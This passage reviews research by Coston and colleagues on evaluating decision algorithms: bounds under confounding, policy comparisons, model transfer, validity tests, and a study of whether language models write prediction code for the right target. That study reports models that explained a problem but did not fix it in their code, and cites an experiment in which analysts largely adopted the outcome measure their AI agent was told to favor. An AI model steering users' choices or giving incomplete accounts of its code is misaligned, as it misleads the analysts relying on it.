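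They applied the method to 372,346 applications to the same Australian bank, which had funded about a third. They trained a credit score on the funded loans and assumed throughout that unfunded applicants were at least as risky as funded ones. If the bank recorded every confounder, the score's mean squared error is 0.143 and its area under the ROC curve is 0.637. If unfunded applicants may be up to twice as likely to default, the error is between 0.138 and 0.182. If they may be up to 1.5 times as likely, the area under the curve is between 0.575 and 0.705.

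The choice of limit would also affect who gets a loan. If the bank funds the least risky third of applicants, switching from the ordinary score to one based on the upper end of the range, with a limit of 2, would reverse the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

Bounds can also show how much confounding it would take to overturn a finding. The score's squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The ranges for the two groups begin to overlap only when the limit reaches 1.69, so the gap holds if unfunded applicants are less than 1.69 times as risky. However, the score ranks applicants about equally well in both groups.

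The lower limit is the weakest part of the application to lending. People who decline a loan because they found a cheaper one elsewhere may well be less likely to default than those who accept. If so, the true values could fall outside the ranges.

### Comparing a new policy with the current one

An agency considering an algorithm may only need to know whether it would do better than current practice, not exactly how accurate it is. In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) show that this comparison can be estimated much more precisely than the algorithm's accuracy.

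Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients and its doctors sent 300 of them for a test. Nobody knows which of the other 700 were ill. A proposed algorithm would test 100 of those 700 and, like the doctors, leave the remaining 600 untested. If the clinic calculates separate ranges for the accuracy of the doctors' policy and the algorithm's, the unknown 700 make each range 70 percentage points wide, and the range for the difference between them is 140 points wide. But both policies treat the 600 patients identically, so those patients add the same amount to both accuracies and cancel out in the comparison. The remaining uncertainty comes only from the 100 patients on whom the policies disagree, and the range for the difference shrinks to 20 points.

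The reduction depends on the measure. There is none for precision, because patients whom neither policy selects don't affect it. To get below the 20 points, the clinic again has to assume a limit on how much the untested patients can differ from the tested ones.

The team tried this on a synthetic version of about 48,000 patient records from the study of health costs that Mullainathan co-wrote. They compared two policies by the share of unenrolled patients who were rightly left out of a care program. Under the existing policy, physicians decided whom to enroll after seeing an algorithm's score. The alternative was to enroll patients by the algorithm's cost predictions alone. With the cancellation, the algorithm alone did worse in every group except white patients under 65. With separate ranges, the comparison was inconclusive for every group except patients aged 65 and over. Guerdan and colleagues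 don't draw conclusions about the real program from these results, since the synthetic records preserve only the averages and covariances of the originals. In their simulations, the narrower range also missed the true difference more often than the wide one when samples were small.

### Moving a model to a new population

Hospitals often adopt models developed elsewhere. The new hospital's patients may be older or sicker, and the original hospital knows the outcome only for patients whose doctors ordered the relevant test. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate how large the model's errors will be at the new hospital before anyone uses it there. Their method requires the features of the new hospital's patients but not their outcomes.

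Let L be the model's error on a patient, by whatever measure the user chooses, and let D = 1 if the original hospital recorded the outcome. The target risk, which is the average error at the new hospital, equals an average over the original hospital's patients:

target risk = average of [ p_T(X)/p_S(X) × D/π_S(X) × L ]

The first weight, p_T(X)/p_S(X), is how common patients with features X are at the new hospital relative to the original one. The second, D/π_S(X), divides by the probability that the original hospital tested such a patient, so each tested patient also represents similar untested ones.

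Suppose 20% of patients at the original hospital are old, compared with 40% at the new one. The model's error is 30% for old patients and 10% for young ones, so the target risk is 18%. The original hospital tested half of its old patients and 80% of its young ones. Each tested old patient gets a weight of 2 × 2 = 4 and each tested young patient gets 0.75 × 1.25 ≈ 0.94, where the first factor corrects for age and the second for testing. The weighted average is 18%, while the plain average over tested patients is 13%. Correcting for testing alone gives 14%, and correcting for age alone gives 16%.

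Ulichney and Coston use a doubly robust version, which predicts the error for each patient at the new hospital and corrects those predictions using the weighted errors from the original hospital. It assumes exchangeability and positivity for the original hospital's testing decisions. It also assumes that patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals, and that no kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital than at the original one.

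They tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at a hospital with a typical mix of patients and evaluated it for three others whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. In the first experiment, they used real patients but simulated the outcomes and testing decisions, so they knew the true error. The new estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. The estimator from Coston's 2020 child-welfare study, which corrects only for missing outcomes, was biased there, and a method that corrects only for the change in population overestimated the error. The new estimator's advantage in overall accuracy was smaller, and each of the other two methods matched it at one hospital.

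The second experiment used real laboratory results, such as troponin, a marker of heart damage. The records contain a result only if a doctor ordered the test. The uncorrected error was well below the new estimate for a marker of heart strain at two of the hospitals and for low blood oxygen at one. In several other cases the methods roughly agreed. The results show that the choice of method matters, but not which method was right, because the true error is unknown.

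Finally, they used simulated data to violate each assumption, one at a time. The estimator stayed nearly unbiased when some kinds of patients were rarely tested, and it held up better than the alternatives when the two populations overlapped less. It became steadily more biased when an unrecorded factor influenced both testing and outcomes, or when patients with the same features had different risks in the two places. It still did no worse than the alternatives in those two cases, but a hospital cannot detect either problem from its own data.

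### Police traffic stops

Police record only the drivers they stop, so their data cannot show how likely a driver is to be stopped. Researchers can still estimate an odds ratio by adding a separate sample of drivers who were not stopped. Suppose police stop 20 of 1,000 Black drivers and 10 of 1,000 otherwise similar white drivers. The odds ratio is (20/980) ÷ (10/990), or about 2. A sample with all 30 stops but only a tenth of the other drivers gives the same ratio, (20/98) ÷ (10/99). *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (Coston and Kennedy, 2022) shows how to average such ratios over different kinds of drivers. The average depends on the overall stop rate, so the paper reports it for a range of plausible rates. Coston presented an audit of this kind, using data from the Stanford Open Policing Project, in a 2023 Princeton University lecture, *Responsible Machine Learning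 through the Lens of Causal Inference*. Interpreting the ratio as bias requires assuming that drivers with the same recorded features don't differ by race in other ways that affect stops, such as how they drive.

### What the user must assume, and what to do with a wide range

The methods for restricted features, equally accurate models and new populations each produce a single number, and all three assume that the records contain every confounder. The method for new populations also assumes that risk carries over from one place to another. Bounds don't require complete records, but the user has to specify how different the unseen cases could be. The user can't estimate that limit from the data without something like a second outcome or a randomly assigned judge. Comparing two policies requires the same kind of limit, but an error in it matters less when the policies mostly agree.

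A wide range is harmless if both ends lead to the same decision. Suppose the bank in the earlier example earns $100 on a loan that is repaid and loses $2,400 on a default, so it breaks even at a risk of 4%. The bank would lend if the range were 1% to 3% and refuse if it were 5% to 60%. The range in the example was 3% to 5%, which doesn't determine the decision, because the bank would expect to gain $25 per loan at one end and lose $25 at the other. Rambachan and colleagues analyze a rule that chooses the action with the best worst case, and under that rule the bank refuses.

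This caution can count against applicants simply because the bank has turned away many people like them in the past. If the bank had funded 270 of the 300 applicants instead of 100, with the same 3% default rate and the same limits, the top of the range would be 3.3% and it would lend, even though the applicants would be no safer. To narrow the range for groups it has rarely funded, the bank has to lend to some of their members or find other evidence of their risk, such as whether they defaulted on a credit card.

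## Testing whether an algorithm predicts the right thing

The methods described so far correct for past decisions, missing records and changes in population, but they assume that the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. If re-referral is a poor stand-in for neglect, a county that uses these methods will accurately predict re-referral but not neglect. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), Coston, Kawakami and colleagues argue that agencies should check whether the recorded outcome is a good measure of what they want to predict before they build a tool.

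### Validity before fairness

The team calls a model valid if it closely reflects the concept its designer intends to measure. Psychologists have long worked on this problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or depression directly. They look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it should, and Coston and her coauthors use the same kinds to evaluate algorithms.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
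|---|---|---|
| Face | Does it look like a measure of the right thing? | A tool that claims to predict criminality from photographs of faces fails here |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | A score for neglect should agree with an established measure of neglect, if there is one |
| Discriminant | Can it be told apart from measures of something else? | Tests of social intelligence correlate highly with tests of mental alertness |
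| Predictive | Does it predict related events later on? | Allegheny County's foster-care score also picked out children at higher risk of hospital visits for injuries |
| External | Does it hold for other people, places and times? | A hotline gets different calls once the law requires teachers to report abuse |

All of these except external validity are parts of construct validity, which is how well an algorithm predicts what it is meant to predict.

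The team sketched a set of questions for an agency to answer in writing. The agency describes the decision, then imagines an oracle that knows the future and writes down what it would ask the oracle. For a hotline, the question might be whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Next, the agency lists the outcomes it records and works out where they differ from the oracle's answer. For example, a child can be re-referred without being harmed, or harmed without being re-referred. People are also more likely to report families of color and poor families again, whatever the true risk. Later, the agency explains why each feature should be related to the outcome, how future calls will differ from past ones, and what it expects to gain from an algorithm.

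Coston and her coauthors chose open questions because they think checklists encourage agencies to deploy by default. A checklist is used to confirm that developers have done everything necessary before release, which assumes there will be a release. The 2022 version is only an outline, and the team left the detailed questions to later work with practitioners.

The argument for settling validity first is that any flaw in the measured outcome also distorts the fairness check. Suppose 20 of 100 released defendants in each of two groups commit a new crime, but police arrest 15 of the 20 in one group and 5 of the 20 in the other. A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly has an error rate of zero in both groups, but it flags 75% of the people who reoffend in the first group and 25% in the second. An unrepresentative sample can also make a fairness check misleading. The team cites work by Nathan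 Kallus and Angela Zhou on police stops in New York, where a model could have equal error rates among the people police stopped and very unequal ones among all residents.

### Correcting the proxy and past decisions together

In *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), Guerdan, Wu and colleagues divide building a model into measurement and prediction. During measurement, the developer decides how recorded data will represent the outcome that matters. During prediction, a model learns to predict whatever the developer chose. Accuracy on new data only shows that the prediction step worked. To find problems that accuracy doesn't reveal, they recommend a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, which involves imagining a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and asking what concerns remain.

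Guerdan and his coauthors list five reasons why a recorded outcome can mislead: errors in the proxy, effects of past decisions, missing outcomes, past decisions that favored certain kinds of cases, and unrecorded confounders. Only proxy errors matter if the decision cannot affect the outcome, as when people in a laboratory use an algorithm to guess the nutritional content of food. Researchers often use tasks like this to study how people work with algorithms, so their experiments omit most of the problems a hospital or county would face.

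In practice the problems interact. Patients in a care program see doctors more often, which can raise their costs even if they are no sicker. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), Guerdan, Coston and colleagues reanalyzed data from the healthcare study that Mullainathan co-wrote. Cost wrongly indicated high medical need for 37% of the low-need patients outside the program and 64% of those enrolled in it. It wrongly indicated low need for 39% of the high-need patients outside the program and 13% of those enrolled. An analyst correcting for the proxy therefore needs separate error rates for each decision.

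With those rates, the correction for cases that share the same features and the same decision is

true risk = (recorded risk − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

Suppose 30% of uninvestigated calls of a certain kind lead to a re-referral. If 60% of the children who come to harm are re-referred, and so are 10% of those who don't, the true risk of harm is (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10), or 40%. The team's method applies this correction when training the model and weights the untreated cases so that they resemble all cases.

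In one simulation, the proxy missed 40% of bad outcomes and gave no false alarms. A model that corrected for neither the proxy's errors nor the effects of past decisions was 54% accurate at predicting the true outcome without intervention. A model that had the true outcomes but ignored the effects of past decisions reached 62%, and one that corrected only for past decisions reached 51%. Correcting for both raised accuracy to 74%, close to the 77% of a model trained directly on the true outcome without intervention.

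The 74% accuracy depends on knowing the proxy's error rates, and it fell to 69% when the team estimated them from the data. The joint correction also isn't always the best choice. When the proxy's false positive and false negative rates were both 20%, the model that corrected only for past decisions did best, at 75%. Equal error rates pull every predicted risk toward 50% but don't move any across it, so they do little harm if the user only needs a yes-or-no prediction.

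Estimating the error rates requires outside knowledge, such as the true rate in the whole population, or that a certain kind of patient definitely has the disease or definitely doesn't. If this knowledge is wrong, the estimates will be too. In data from Oregon's health insurance lottery, the method did badly when the team assumed that some people were certain to have the bad outcome, because the highest estimated risk was about 85%. The team could tell only because it had the true outcomes and had added the proxy errors itself.

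### A test for predicting the wrong outcome

Coston's 2026 test of discriminant validity doesn't need the proxy's error rates. She borrows its logic from placebo trials, in which researchers look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Here they check how well the algorithm predicts something it has no business predicting. The test has four steps:

1. **Choose the outcomes.** The analyst picks one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for the real goal, and an impermissible one. For an admissions algorithm the impermissible outcome might be race, and for a depression test it might be anxiety.
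2. **Calibrate.** For each outcome separately, the analyst uses held-out data to convert the algorithm's scores into probabilities of that outcome.
3. **Compare losses.** For each person in the evaluation data, the analyst calculates a loss for every outcome, which is larger the further the probability was from what happened.
4. **Test.** With one permissible outcome, the analyst tests whether losses are systematically larger for the impermissible one. With several, the analyst ranks the losses within each person and averages the rank of the impermissible outcome. Shuffling the outcomes within each person many times shows how often chance would produce an average that high.

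The algorithm has to predict the permissible outcomes better than it predicts race. It can still predict race to some degree, since race may be correlated with the real goal because of past inequality.

Coston tried the test on law school records. The algorithm used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Adding either gender or race gave each student four losses, so the average rank expected by chance was 2.5. The algorithm passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A version trained to hide race from its scores also failed.

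The result still depends partly on how common each outcome is, although calibration is meant to prevent this. The records code 93% of the students as white, so after calibration, a score with no information about race would give every student a 93% chance of being white. Under log loss, the measure Coston used here, the loss would be 0.07 for each white student, compared with 0.69 for a coin-flip guess about above-median grades. Race could therefore rank well even if the algorithm's scores contained no information about it.

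The area under the ROC curve does not have this problem, and it supports both results for the standard algorithm. It was 0.89 for race, 0.50 for gender, and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the permissible outcomes. The race-hiding version's failure is harder to interpret because its scores were less correlated with race than with any permissible outcome, so the 93% may explain the failure.

When there are several permissible outcomes, an algorithm can also pass the test without meeting Coston's definition, which requires it to predict all of them better than the impermissible one. For example, if race ranked third out of four outcomes for every student, its average rank would be 3 and the algorithm would pass, even though it predicted race better than one of the permissible outcomes.

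A failed test is inconclusive because the procedure limits the chance of a false pass, usually to 5%, but not the chance that a sound algorithm fails. With too few people in the data, a real difference in losses may be too small to detect. Coston therefore advises collecting more data first. If the algorithm still fails, the developer should reconsider the choice of outcome, and whether the task suits prediction, before training alternatives. The developer also has to list the candidate models in advance and correct for the number of tests, since a model will eventually pass by luck if enough are tested.

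Her second example was COMPAS. She used re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome and tested it against being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS failed both tests, though only narrowly for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Passing would have proved little, because re-arrest depends on policing as well as on crime. An algorithm can therefore predict re-arrest better than it predicts race and still not predict crime. The data also exclude defendants who stayed in jail, whom the tool is supposed to assess too. Coston presents the example as a warning against using the test alone.

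### Whether language models choose the right target

Analysts increasingly ask large language models to write their prediction code, which may leave the model to choose what to predict. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favor. In November 2026, Zhang and Coston reported how well these models handle decision dependency. They chose this problem because it can be fixed by training only on cases that received the baseline decision.

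They tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each request described a task, listed the variables, showed ten rows of data and asked for code. The tasks were to predict re-referral for a child-welfare hotline, costs for a healthcare program and earnings for a job-training program. Seven versions of the prompt gave different amounts of guidance. Each model received each version 30 times for each of four datasets, two of which were variants of the child-welfare records, for a total of 9,240 responses. Code counted as correct if it trained only on untreated cases, with or without weighting them to represent everyone, or if it included the decision as a feature and set it to "no intervention" when predicting.

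The table shows the results without guidance. The last column counts responses that explained the problem in words but didn't fix it in the code.

| Task | Older models: correct | Newer models: correct | Newer models: explained, not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0 of 169 | 34 of 150 | 86 of 150 |
| Healthcare | 0 of 180 | 3 of 150 | 60 of 150 |
| Employment | 36 of 180 | 117 of 150 | 21 of 150 |

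Many of the responses in the last column included a warning that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention. The warning appeared in all 21 employment responses and 63 of the 86 for child welfare, but only 25 of the 60 for healthcare. An analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation would get an observational model in every case.

Three of the prompts explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and how staff would use the predictions. With these, the newer models wrote correct code in 1,345 of 1,350 responses. With the shortest of the three, the older models wrote correct code in 51% to 57% of responses. When the prompt stated the target, the assumption and the procedure, both the newer and older models were correct at least 99% of the time. These results offer limited reassurance, because an analyst who can explain how past interventions changed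 the outcomes already understands the problem, and one who can't is more likely to send the request without guidance.

Even correct code relies on exchangeability, but the responses rarely mentioned this. When the prompt told the models to train on untreated cases, only 21% of the newer models' correct responses and 2% of the older models' mentioned any assumption behind the procedure.

Zhang and Coston did not run the code, so they don't know whether it worked or how accurate its predictions would have been. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the older models tested, scored the responses, and one of the authors checked samples by hand. The two agreed on whether the code was correct for 104 of 105 responses in the main check of the newer models. The high employment score may reflect the models' familiarity with the data, which causal inference researchers have used for decades. Zhang and Coston renamed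 the variables and altered the numbers slightly, but some responses still named source datasets. The study also does not consider proxy outcomes, so a healthcare response could count as correct even if its code predicted costs instead of medical need.

### When a valid tool should still not be used

Coston's papers treat validity as necessary but not sufficient to justify using an algorithm. The 2022 paper also requires that the tool fit the values of the people it affects and behave consistently over time and for different users. Coston wrote in 2026 that passing her test does not show that an algorithm is "fair, appropriate, or ready for deployment". She and Zhang add that a valid child-welfare model would still raise concerns about surveillance and institutional power.

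*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) traces many failures of public-sector AI to early choices, such as how to turn a policy goal into a prediction problem. The guidebook is meant to help people decide whether to go ahead with a proposal and on what conditions. Kawakami and colleagues describe the first version as a work in progress.

Liu and colleagues argue that introducing a prediction tool amounts to a change of policy, so an agency should ask whether it leaves people better off than the alternative, usually a combination of priority rules and staff judgment. The record is mixed. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising program raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. But a widely used hospital sepsis alarm missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, while setting off alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

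Angelina Wang, a co-author of the 2025 paper, and her colleagues dispute that it is legitimate to make consequential decisions about people by predicting what they will do. They argue that the same failings recur across applications and that developers must justify each system. This is a serious challenge to Coston's approach, since her own papers document many of those failings. She offers remedies for poor proxies, decision dependency and missing outcomes, but most of them rest on assumptions that nobody can check with the available data. Even if those assumptions hold, an accurate risk score doesn't help a family if the county has no services to offer, and it can make the shortage look like a technical problem of choosing the right families.

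Coston and her coauthors concede much of this. In the 2022 paper, they place their work in the tradition of activists who refuse technology, and they accept that a perfect match between data and purpose is generally impossible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prediction tools can lend legitimacy to austerity, and that more resources might achieve more than rationing them better. These papers propose judging each tool separately, and none concludes that agencies should give up prediction in general.

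That approach depends on who answers the questions, because an agency that wants a tool has a reason to answer favorably. The 2022 team suggested publishing the answers and having an independent board review them, but warned that reviewers have their own biases. Rejecting a tool also leaves the decision to staff and rules that may be biased, so Liu and colleagues want agencies to compare the tool with them. Few agencies can do so yet, because developers have mostly tested these tools for accuracy and not for whether they improve people's lives.
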